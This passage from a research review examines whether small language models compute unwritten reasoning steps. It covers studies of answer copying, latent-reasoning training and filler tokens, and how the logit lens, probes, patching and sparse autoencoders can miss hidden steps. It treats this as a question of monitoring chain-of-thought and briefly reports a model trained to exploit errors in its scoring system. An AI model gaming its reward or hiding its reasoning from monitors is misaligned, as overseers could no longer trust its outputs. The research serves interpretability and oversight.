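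The text could also be predicted only a short way ahead. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then generally fell. It stayed high over more tokens on tasks with very regular working, such as counting digits. The length of the working was also predictable for digit counting, but this doesn't require the model to plan, since a longer string takes longer to count. Predictions of length were unreliable for the path problems, where the length depends on the path rather than the size of the input.

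On easier multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the answer was partly predictable from the first few tokens of the working. Xu and colleagues call this early prediction a coarse "gist", because in Qwen3-32B it was usually less accurate than the answer the model gave without any working.

The signal was strong enough to identify questions that didn't need working. The researchers let the seven-billion-parameter model write five tokens, then made it answer if the early signal's confidence was high. The model skipped its working on 40 percent of the common-sense questions and 30 percent of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but on none of the digit-counting problems. Average accuracy across the 12 tasks fell by less than half a point. For many of the easy questions, then, the written steps contributed little to the answer.

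Early answers seem more common in very large models. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with smaller models distilled from it, also on MMLU. In DeepSeek-R1, a probe could decode the final answer accurately early in the reasoning. In the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, probe accuracy stayed flat until late in the reasoning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half.

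Models also make some decisions outside arithmetic before they write out their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the model's internal vectors towards the opposite choice changed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision. This doesn't conflict with the arithmetic findings, because a choice between two actions may need no intermediate results, but it shows that whether a model decides before it writes depends on the task.

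### Copying the last number

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, finds that once a small model's working is complete, errors in the steps often don't change the answer. One would expect them to change it if the model computed the answer as it wrote. The study tested three models with one to two billion parameters on the first 500 test problems in GSM8K. With normal working, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 67.0 percent, Llama-3.2-1B 45.6 percent and Gemma-2-2B 66.2 percent.

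Liu changed the working for problems that each model had solved and put it back at the start of the model's reply, followed by "####", the marker that introduces the answer in GSM8K. The model had to continue from there. This separates writing the steps from reading an answer off them, which normally run together. The experiment tests only how the models read off the answer, and Liu makes no claim about what they compute while writing the steps.

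The table shows how often the models still gave the correct answer. The rows use slightly different subsets of the problems.

| Text before the answer marker | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | Gemma-2-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original working | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Wrong numbers in the steps, correct answer kept | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Wrong numbers everywhere | 7.9 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Correct steps, wrong answer | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
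| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| No working | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Gemma-2-2B scored lower even with the original working because it handles text inserted in this way poorly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, wrong numbers in the steps made almost no difference as long as the correct answer was still there. When the steps were correct but the answer was wrong, Qwen repeated the wrong number 92 percent of the time and Llama 91 percent.

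The models can make some use of the written steps. When the working stopped before the answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 39.9 percent of the problems, compared with 10.6 percent without any working. About three quarters of the problems that it and Llama-3.2-1B solved this way needed only a single operation to get from the last visible result to the answer. When the working ended in a wrong number, the models could not reach the answer even with a single operation.

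The order of the steps mattered little for the same reason. With the steps shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 68 percent of the benefit of written working and Llama-3.2-1B kept 83 percent. Most of the loss came from moving the answer away from the end. When Liu shuffled the other steps but kept the answer last, the models recovered 99 and 93 percent of what they had lost. Shuffling the individual tokens, which breaks up the numbers, removed the benefit entirely.

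The wording around the number matters, as well as its position. Liu added a wrong number after the correct answer and varied the phrase that introduced that wrong number.

| Added text | Qwen2.5-1.5B copies it (%) | Llama-3.2-1B copies it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "the answer is X" | 89 | 88 |
| "actually it should be X" | 77 | 85 |
| X alone | 45 | 26 |
| "Note: X" | 21 | 34 |

The models therefore copy a number near the end that the text presents as the answer. This is reasonable, since the number just before the "####" marker is nearly always the right one to put after it. A model that continues "the answer is 51 ####" with 51 may just be keeping its reply consistent. Gemma-2-2B copied less often, repeating an added wrong number only 12 to 19 percent of the time on problems where the inserted text worked properly.

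Liu also let the models write freely. Their final answers matched the last number in their working 96 to 97 percent of the time, and at least 90 percent of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu treats the match on wrong answers as evidence of copying, but it is weak evidence because a model that made a mistake, wrote the result as its last step and then reported it would show the same match. The edited texts are stronger evidence because they separate the last number from the calculation that should lead to it.

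In Llama-3.2-1B, a few attention heads do much of the copying. Disabling the five heads that attended most to the correct answer in the text cut accuracy from 99 to 79 percent, while disabling five random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, disabling the top five heads had no effect, and Liu had to disable 17 to halve accuracy.

### Do models with seven or eight billion parameters still copy?

Liu repeated some of the tests on 200 problems with two larger models. Qwen2.5-7B copied an added wrong number about 10 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 5 to 32 percent of the time, depending on the number. Both still relied heavily on finding the correct answer somewhere in the text. But wrong numbers in the steps lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 points, compared with less than one point for Llama-3.2-1B, so the larger model seems to use the steps more.

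Garcia finds much more copying at this size. In these tests, the working for each GSM8K problem is correct, but its last line states a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59 percent of the time, the 14-billion-parameter version 6 percent, and the 32-billion one 1 percent. When the last line was more forceful, Qwen2.5-7B never gave the correct answer. Garcia reports that it followed the wrong one every time, but that count ignores stray minus signs in the replies, and 30 percent of replies matched the wrong answer exactly.

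The two studies probably disagree about Qwen2.5-7B partly because they insert the wrong answer differently. Liu adds it after a complete solution, so the text still states the correct answer just before it. Garcia replaces the line that states the correct answer, so only the calculations remain to contradict the wrong one. Position also mattered within Garcia's tests, where Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer only 2 percent of the time when it appeared in a heading before the question.

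The effect also appears when the model writes the working itself. In that case, Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong last line 69 percent of the time, about as often as with steps from the test set.

Copying also affects a common test of which steps matter, in which researchers put errors into one part of the working and measure the loss of accuracy. For Qwen2.5-3B, errors in the last third reduced accuracy from 97 to 21 percent. After Garcia removed the line that states the answer, the same test reduced accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent, so most of the original drop came from damage to the stated answer rather than to the reasoning in that third.

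### Depending on the text without following its logic

These findings fit together if writing the steps and reporting the answer are separate stages. Suppose a small model writes "42 + 20 = 62, 62 − 15 = 47, so the answer is 47". It computes 62 just before writing it, uses the written 62 to compute 47, and then copies 47 as its answer. Kudo and Xu and their colleagues mainly studied how the model computes the values as it writes, while Liu studied the final copying step. If a researcher changes the last line to "so the answer is 51", the model is likely to answer 51, because by then it only has to copy the answer.

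Copying also occurs within the working that Kudo and colleagues studied. To write "A = 1 + 5", Qwen2.5-7B copied the 5 from "B = 5" instead of adding 2 and 3 again. A wrong value, once written, can therefore pass into later steps unchecked.

Whether the written working is faithful depends on the definition of "faithful". Kudo and colleagues call it faithful because the answer depends on the text and the model hasn't settled on an answer before writing. Liu sets a stricter standard, that the answer should depend on the intermediate steps and not just on a number at the end. Small models often meet the first standard on multi-step arithmetic, but the smallest ones clearly fail the second when the text already states an answer.

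Failing the second standard is not a sign of hidden reasoning. When Qwen2.5-1.5B repeats a wrong number from its working, it does less internal computation than the steps call for, and the source of its answer is visible in the working. The failure still matters to anyone monitoring the steps, because even when the steps are correct, the answer may not have come from them. For the smallest models, Liu recommends checking the answer directly instead of relying on a score for each step.

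Small models therefore seem to do little unwritten multi-step reasoning on arithmetic when they can write out each step. In the working that Kudo and colleagues prescribed, each written result needs at most one new addition or subtraction, which the model does just before writing the result. When a model chooses how to write its working, it can do more unwritten computation by combining more operations on one line. For example, a model that writes "42 + 20 − 15 = 47" leaves out the intermediate result, 62, and has to get from the numbers to 47 internally, as in a no-CoT test.

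## What happens when small models are trained to reason without words?

Models trained to solve multi-step problems without writing the steps are a good test of interpretability tools, because their training is meant to produce hidden steps. Researchers build these models by gradually removing the written steps during training, feeding a model's own vectors back to it in place of words, or running the same layers several times.

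### Removing the written steps bit by bit

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, start with a model that writes out its working and then delete more and more of the working from its training examples. For 12 × 34, the full working is 48 + 360, from 12 × 4 and 12 × 30. The model first learns to write all of this before the answer, 408. The researchers then remove the first token, so that the model has to begin with the next one, and continue until it goes straight from the problem to the answer. If x is the problem, z₁ to zₘ the tokens of the working, y the answer and s the number of tokens removed so far, training minimises

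−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x).

Each removal makes the task suddenly harder, which can destabilize training. The researchers therefore occasionally remove a few tokens early to prepare the model for the next stage.

They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The table shows how often the model multiplied two numbers correctly after each kind of training.

| Digits in each number | Written working (%) | Direct answers only (%) | Gradual removal (%) |
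|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

Multiplying two nine-digit numbers normally takes about 246 tokens of written working. The model learned to leave out all of this working. It wrote the product one digit at a time, starting with the units, so it could spread the calculation over as many as 18 forward passes instead of one. With eleven-digit numbers, it could not learn to leave out all of the working.

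The gains are smaller on GSM8K, where the answer is only a token or two. Mistral 7B solved 51 percent of the problems after gradual removal, 38 percent after training on direct answers and 68 percent with written working. Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, solved 31, 28 and 74 percent under the same three conditions. So Mistral learned to do a good part of its working internally, but Phi-3 learned to do almost none.

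### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines what gradual removal teaches a tiny transformer with two layers and four attention heads in each. The researchers trained it from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. With gradual removal it got every test problem right, while the same network trained on direct answers got less than 1 percent right.

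Long multiplication works column by column. If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them, and so on, then

total for column k = sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1.

The last digit of each column's total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

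The middle digits of a longer product are the hardest because they depend on many input digits. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands column adds four products to a carry that depends on six others. The network trained on direct answers learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the middle four. It got about 81 percent of the individual digits right, but almost no complete answers. When Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time, changes to the earlier digits didn't affect the network's scores for the middle digits as they should have.

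In a plain-language account of the study, the University of Chicago explains that training gets stuck in a local optimum, where small adjustments to the network no longer improve its answers even though a much better solution exists. Bai and colleagues found the same failure in a 12-layer network, but they also cite an earlier model with two billion parameters that reached 95 percent, so the university overstates the problem when it says that the model stays trapped "no matter how long it trains, or how large it scales". Deng and colleagues got 29 percent from GPT-2 Small, which had already been trained on general text and was trained on ten times as many multiplication examples.

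In the first layer of the successful network, each head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about that pair at the current position, with different pairs stored at different positions. When the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the relevant pairs. For example, at the position of b₂, one first-layer head stores information about a₁ and b₁, and another stores information about a₀ and b₂. The network uses both pairs to calculate the hundreds column.

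Bai and colleagues describe these as stored partial products. A head writes a weighted sum of the two digits' vectors, so it records which digits to multiply, and a later part of the network presumably multiplies them. The network represents digits with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, similar to the periodic representations that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in larger models.

A linear probe could also read the column totals from the second layer much more accurately than in the failed network. The researchers therefore attached a linear readout to two heads in the second layer and rewarded the network during training when the readout predicted each column total. The two-layer network then reached 99 percent accuracy without seeing any written steps.

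Two layers were therefore enough, but the model had not learned the method through ordinary training. Supplying the missing quantity fixed the failure, which also supports the explanation. But this remedy requires researchers to know in advance which hidden quantity the model needs, and that is rarely possible outside textbook arithmetic.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the number format instead. Writing a number as a line of digits puts digits that must be combined far apart. If the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. The argument is sound for a purpose-built network, but language models read numbers as a line of text, so they still face the difficulty.

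### Feeding vectors back in place of words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method that feeds the last layer's vector back into the model as its next input in place of a token.

Training starts with written reasoning and replaces it one step at a time. In the first stage, one or more vectors replace the first written step. In the next stage, vectors replace the first two steps, and so on. Training scores only the remaining text, so a vector has to help the model predict that text but doesn't have to match the step it replaced.

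Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced CODI, a method that trains one model in two modes at once. In teacher mode, the model writes its working and then the answer. In student mode, it produces six vectors and then the answer. Training also pulls the student's internal vectors towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". The researchers leave the last written step out of the teacher's examples. Otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step, as Liu found small models do, and the student would have little to learn from the teacher.

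The table compares the methods on GSM8K, using the scores that Shen and colleagues report.

| Training | GPT-2 Small (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written working | 44.1 | 61.6 |
| Direct answers only | 19.1 | 30.9 |
| Gradual removal | 30.1 | 19.0 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | – |
| CODI | 43.7 | 55.6 |

CODI nearly matches written working in GPT-2 Small and comes fairly close in the one-billion-parameter Llama model. Its gain over direct answers may not come entirely from the six vectors, because CODI models, unlike the direct-answer models, are also trained on written solutions.

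A fairer comparison is to train one model to answer directly, with vectors and with written working, then test it in each mode. In one such test, Llama-3.2-1B solved 36.7 percent of GSM8K directly, 41.6 percent with vectors and 42.1 percent with written working. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, repeated the comparison with Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. The effect of the vectors ranged from a gain of 5.9 points, for CODI on GPT-2 Small, to a loss of 2.4 points, for CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on written solutions, which also helps the model when it answers directly.

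### Reading the steps in a CODI model

The clearest evidence of readable hidden steps comes from a small experiment on a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers wrote 20 templates for three-step word problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

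The logit lens showed 8 at the third of the six vectors and 16 at the fifth. The same two positions held the intermediate results across all 1,000 problems, often even when the model's answer was wrong. The final answer didn't appear in the vectors, as expected, since the training examples leave out the last step.

The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the model relies on these values. They replaced a vector with an average over other problems that had either the same intermediate result or a different one. At the third and fifth positions, an average with the same value left accuracy unchanged, while one with a different value lowered it. At the other positions, neither replacement had any effect. Replacing the vectors after the fifth with random ones did not lower accuracy, so the model did not need them.

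In a stricter test, the researchers changed the second intermediate result and checked for a specific new answer. If the 16 becomes 20, for example, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. It gave the predicted answer in a minority of cases, but much more often than after a random replacement. The same swap test has had only small effects on arithmetic in ordinary small models.

One reason for the modest rate is that the model can partly solve the problem from the original numbers, which are still in the prompt. The researchers therefore averaged those numbers out of the prompt, which reduced accuracy from 55 percent to almost zero. Restoring the original six vectors raised accuracy to about 20 percent. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate results did equally well, and vectors with different intermediate results didn't help at all. So the model uses the stored values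 but needs more than those to reach its normal accuracy.

### Longer chains leave fewer readable steps

All these problems had two intermediate results and a fixed structure. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) varied the number of steps. They trained a tiny three-layer CODI model on problems in which each step multiplies the current value by a new number and adds 1, modulo 50. For example, starting from 7, multiplying by 3 and adding 1 gives 22. Multiplying that by 4 and adding 1 gives 89, which is 39 modulo 50.

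On two-step problems like this, Liang and Pan could use the logit lens to read the intermediate result, 22, at all six vectors. Patching showed that the early positions mattered most. They changed the 3 in the prompt, then pasted in single vectors from the original run. This restored the right answer in every case at the marker that opens the hidden reasoning, in about 80 percent of cases at the first vector, in about 70 percent at the second, and never at the later ones.

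At least some of those later vectors were useful, however. When the researchers let the answer draw on only one position at a time, each of the first four vectors recovered most of the accuracy. Patching one late vector probably failed because the answer could still draw on the wrong value from the earlier ones.

The model copied the last number in the problem, 4, directly from the prompt to the answer position rather than through the six vectors, and combined it there with the 22. Patching the vectors therefore had no effect when the researchers changed the 4.

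With three steps, both intermediate results were readable. With four or more steps, even as many as 31, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Giving the model up to 20 vectors didn't make it form a longer chain.

One explanation is that multiplying modulo 50 often erases information about the earlier steps. Multiplying by 10, for example, erases most of it by leaving only five possible results. When multipliers are drawn at random from 1 to 49, about 59 percent erase at least some information, so a model can often predict the answer from the last few numbers and a rough summary of the rest. When Liang and Pan used modulo 41 instead, no multiplier could erase information, because 41 is prime. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable.

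The early steps are therefore missing at least partly because the task allowed a shortcut with fewer steps, which the model had learned. A tool that finds only the last two steps of a 31-step problem may be describing the model correctly.

### Readable steps and useful steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for whole solutions instead of single values. They searched the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked highest at each vector for the steps of a known solution. One problem asks how long someone spends on three crosswords of 10 minutes each and eight sudokus of 5 minutes each. In a Coconut model, they found 30, then 40, then 70 among these tokens, in the same order as in a written solution.

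The search found a complete solution for 65 to 93 percent of the GSM8K problems that the models answered correctly, and for 24 to 36 percent of those they got wrong. As a check, the researchers also searched for five solutions taken from unrelated problems and found one of these only 2 to 8 percent of the time, so most of the matches are not coincidences.

The high rates depend on letting the search take numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. Without the numbers from the question, the rate for three of the four models fell to between 8 and 17 percent. These models store results in their vectors but seldom the numbers used to calculate those results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also stress that a readable solution doesn't prove the model used it.

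*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) pursues this point by adding controls. One control is a GPT-2 Small model trained in the same stages as Coconut, but it receives learned filler tokens instead of its own vectors, so nothing passes from its last layer back to its first. Yet its filler positions showed correct intermediate results more often than CODI's vectors did. In every model tested, the order of the vectors matched the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps.

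Readable intermediate results therefore don't prove that feeding vectors back creates a chain of steps. The values may still be meaningful, because the control model learned from the same written solutions and may compute some of the same results in parallel.

Removing the vectors or filler tokens altogether measures more directly how much they matter. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a logic test in which a model must follow a chain of statements such as "every X is a Y".

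| GPT-2 Small version | GSM8K (%) | Removed (%) | ProsQA (%) | Removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Learned filler tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

The vectors matter for arithmetic, especially in Coconut, but hardly at all for ProsQA. Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut solves ProsQA by keeping several possible paths in one vector and gradually ruling out the wrong ones. If the model gets the same score without the vectors, it doesn't need that search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that models rarely needed any vectors on ProsQA.

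Results on larger models suggest the same conclusion but are less detailed. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3-4B. Setting a single vector to zero changed 10 to 20 percent or more of GSM8K answers in several models, and fewer in the stronger ones. Each written step mostly influenced the next one, but the vectors often directly influenced much later vectors, so their order needn't match the order of the steps.

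Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. In models of up to eight billion parameters, they found that a linear map could approximately recover the representation of a written step from the matching vectors, and they conclude that the vectors faithfully encode the reasoning. Their interventions support this conclusion less well. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7 percent of the answers, and replacing them with vectors from another problem changed only 2.5 percent, whereas replacing written working with that of another problem changed 95 percent. These models therefore depend far less on the vectors than on written steps, even if the vectors resemble those steps.

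### Running the same layers again

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. Unlike Coconut and CODI, which learn from worked solutions, Huginn needs no special training data. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it can repeat as often as the user chooses, and two closing layers. With 16 repeats, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers.

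Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for hidden steps in Huginn using 2,000 arithmetic problems with three single-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. The model had to answer without writing out its working and got only 19 percent right. For the main test, the researchers kept 67 problems that it had solved and whose intermediate result and answer were different single digits.

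In Huginn, the intermediate result and the answer both quickly became more likely during the first few repeats, and the answer mostly ranked higher. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result should have become likely in an early repeat and the answer in a later one. Around the sixth repeat, the intermediate result briefly ranked above the answer in most examples, which Lu and colleagues could not explain.

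The decoded output also depended on the layer and the method. At the last layer of the repeated block, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse". Decoding the same vector after passing it through the two closing layers gave digits. At the first layer of the block, the logit lens gave digits, while decoding through the closing layers gave general words such as "answer".

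Huginn's training may explain part of this. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the training scores only the output of the closing layers, so it doesn't push the vectors between repeats into a form that the logit lens can read. Training for the looped Ouro models scores a prediction after every loop, but Merin found at most slight use of an intermediate sum in Ouro-1.4B.

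Huginn's scores give little reason to expect many hidden steps. Without written working, it solved 3.1 percent of GSM8K with 4 repeats and 4.9 percent with 32, and further repeats didn't help. With written working, it solved 24.9 percent, or 38.1 percent under looser marking. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that each repeated layer in Huginn converges to a fixed point, a vector that further repeats no longer change, which would explain why extra repeats stop helping. Huginn may do very little hidden reasoning on these problems, so the study by Lu and colleagues is weak evidence that the tools miss it.

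### Would ordinary training produce the same steps?

Small models can learn to use hidden steps, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why ordinary ones show so few in arithmetic. A two-layer network can learn to combine stored pairs of digits into a long product, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model can learn to store an intermediate result and use it. Llama-3-8B has far more capacity than either.

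However, these models had help that ordinary models don't get. Bai and colleagues' network failed without gradual removal or the added signal. In Liang and Pan's experiments, the readable intermediate results disappeared when the researchers removed both the teacher's written steps and the training that aligned the student with the teacher. Removing only the alignment left the results in place, so they seem to depend mostly on the written steps. Huginn, which had many extra layers but no training aimed at hidden steps, showed no clear sign of them.

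Ordinary training could still produce some hidden steps in a similar way. Small models' training text contains many worked solutions, and learning from these seems to improve direct answers too. But ordinary training doesn't gradually remove the written steps, and nobody has measured how much of the working these models learn to do internally.

The CODI results show that the logit lens and patching can find an intermediate result in a small model when the model uses one, which makes the weak findings in ordinary models a little more informative. If Qwen2.5-7B relied on a similar value in a similar format for short algebra problems, Merin's swaps should have had a larger effect. But the format may differ, since CODI's vectors learn to stand in for written steps, which probably makes them unusually easy to read.

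## What can interpretability tools miss or wrongly report?

Interpretability tools found only faint traces of hidden arithmetic steps in ordinary small models. Either the models take few such steps or the tools miss them. To tell which, researchers need to know how often each tool misses a real step and how often it reports one that doesn't exist.

### Values behind rows of dots

Interpretability tools have their best record of detecting hidden steps in much larger models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open-weight models with 671 billion and about a trillion parameters. They put filler, such as a row of dots, between each question and its answer, which makes both models more accurate. One problem gives ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then asks for 3da − 79. A model working in order would compute 102, 81, 243 and finally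 164, but only dots appear before the answer.

The method for recovering such values needs no training and no knowledge of the right answer:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average probability over all problems, which removes tokens that are always likely.
3. Add up the remainder across layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
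4. Show this list to another language model, the judge, and ask which values the first model was working with. The judge doesn't see the problem.

The table shows how often the hidden value appeared among the top two tokens and among the judge's top two guesses. For sums of two facts, both facts had to appear. The figures cover only problems the models solved.

| Task | Model | Tokens alone (%) | With judge (%) |
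|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 94.3 |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 82.3 |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 90.0 |
| A letter in an unnamed city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 92.7 |
| A letter in an unnamed city or element | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 90.2 |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 |

An earlier version of *Reading Between the Dots*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, reported 80 to 95 percent on the first three tasks with a judge.

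The judge's figures partly reflect its own knowledge. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two true values in DeepSeek V3's lists with random numbers, the judge still named both facts 39.2 percent of the time, probably because the lists also contain fragments of element names, from which it can work out an atomic number. The equations contain no such clues, and the judge adds almost nothing there, so the figures for tokens alone are a better guide to how well the method would work on arithmetic.

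To test whether the models use these values, the researchers copied the stored vectors that attention reads at the filler positions from a source problem into another problem. In 409 pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but different middle values, this moved the source problem's answer from about 236th place to 15th in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible next tokens. The model's answer changed in 34.7 percent of pairs, but it became the source problem's answer in only 6.4 percent. For problems with one fact plus a number, it became the source problem's answer in 13 percent.

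For sums of two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable produced 93 percent of the effect of transplanting the whole filler region, and the other 41 positions had little effect. This is good evidence that the readable values influence the answer, although the low rate of complete swaps suggests that the model also uses information elsewhere.

### A tiny model that needs its dots

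Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, had earlier trained a four-layer network with 34 million parameters to compute while outputting dots. Its task, 3SUM, was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a string of digits, and three items count as adding up to zero if the sum of their digits in each position ends in 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items meet this condition because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

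With twelve items, the network was right 100 percent of the time with dots and 66 percent of the time without them, which is close to guessing on this data. It learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples showed written steps that it could carry out in parallel. The dots did not help when the written steps depended on one another.

Pfau and colleagues checked that useful computation happened at the dots. They froze the network except for its last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. The network reached 98 percent accuracy with 60 percent of the dots. On an easier version of the task that needs no dots, 2 percent of the dots were enough for a perfect score, so the retrained layer alone didn't create the need for dots.

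Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a network of the same design and tried to read its steps with the logit lens. Numbers appeared in the first two layers. By the last layer, the dot was the top-ranked token, and a number from the written steps often ranked second. Bharadwaj reports in a post on the work, *Understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, that replacing every dot with the second-ranked token left all the final answers unchanged.

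This decoding is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of the training examples contained written steps, so the second-ranked token may only be what the network would have written in the other format. The lists had seven items, and Pfau and colleagues found that a network could learn lists of six without any dots. Bharadwaj also used the dependent kind of written steps, and the earlier network had not learned to use its dots from those. So the new network may have found its answers without using the numbers that the logit lens showed.

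A commenter on the post also objects that nothing in the training rewarded the network for hiding its steps. The commenter suggests harder tests, such as giving the network fewer dots than steps or penalising it when another model can work out the answer from the filler.

Neither demonstration involves a small model as defined here, because the models have either far fewer than one billion parameters or far more than ten billion.

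### How a real step can go unseen

The logit lens can detect only values that a model stores in the directions of vocabulary tokens, so it misses anything held in attention patterns or in other directions, as Brauer and colleagues note. They got nearly the same readings from a related tool, the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which has the same restriction. Tokenization can also hide intermediate results in small models. Qwen2.5-7B splits 62 into a 6 and a 2, so no single token can reveal that result, whereas Llama-3-8B has a token for 62.

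A value may also be missing because the model skipped that step. In the equation problem, 3 × (2ab − 21) − 79 simplifies to 6ab − 142, so a model can reach 164 without computing 81. The lens didn't rank the middle value in its top two in 18 percent of equation problems, and the model may have skipped the step in some of these.

Probes fail when they assume the wrong encoding. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tested several probes on Gemma 2 2B to read the first digit of three-digit sums. A linear regression did poorly in every layer, but a probe that reads digits as angles, which suits a model that stores digits in a circle, reached about 92 percent accuracy in the last layers.

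The reason is easy to see on a perfect dial with ten digits. The regression has to predict the digit from a straight-line formula,

digit ≈ b + w₁ × cos(36° × digit) + w₂ × sin(36° × digit).

The best choice of weights gives about 1.9 for both 1 and 3, and 3.5 for both 0 and 4, so the formula doesn't distinguish the digits in each pair, even though the dial shows every digit exactly. A logistic probe, which learns a separate set of weights for each digit, did about as well as the angle probe. The meaning of "a linear probe found nothing" therefore depends on which linear probe the researcher used.

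Activation patching can miss a value when several positions hold copies of it. If a researcher replaces one copy, the model may still read the others, as happened with the later vectors in Liang and Pan's tiny CODI model. Patching every position avoids this, but it also carries over the original numbers, so the researcher can't tell which value changed the answer.

Ablation can similarly miss a mechanism that has backup pathways. Disabling five attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect, and if Liu had stopped there, the experiment would have wrongly suggested that the model doesn't copy written answers. Ablation could also miss a value spread over many neurons, because removing any one of them has little effect.

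Sparse autoencoders lose whatever they fail to rebuild. Their usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the mean. An autoencoder can lose an important value despite a high score. For example, Merin's trace of a + b in Ouro-1.4B was so faint that an autoencoder could drop it and still score 0.99 on the model's vectors.

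A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct a vector well yet lack the right feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, whose size Anthropic has not published. Its developers had trained it to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive behind them. In earlier work, an autoencoder whose training text included documents describing those errors had helped auditors find the motive. An autoencoder may likewise miss a rare kind of intermediate result because of the text it was trained on.

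### Reading 62 from a model that never added

False positives are easiest to see with a probe. Suppose a vector holds 42 and 20 separately, as

h = 42u + 20v,

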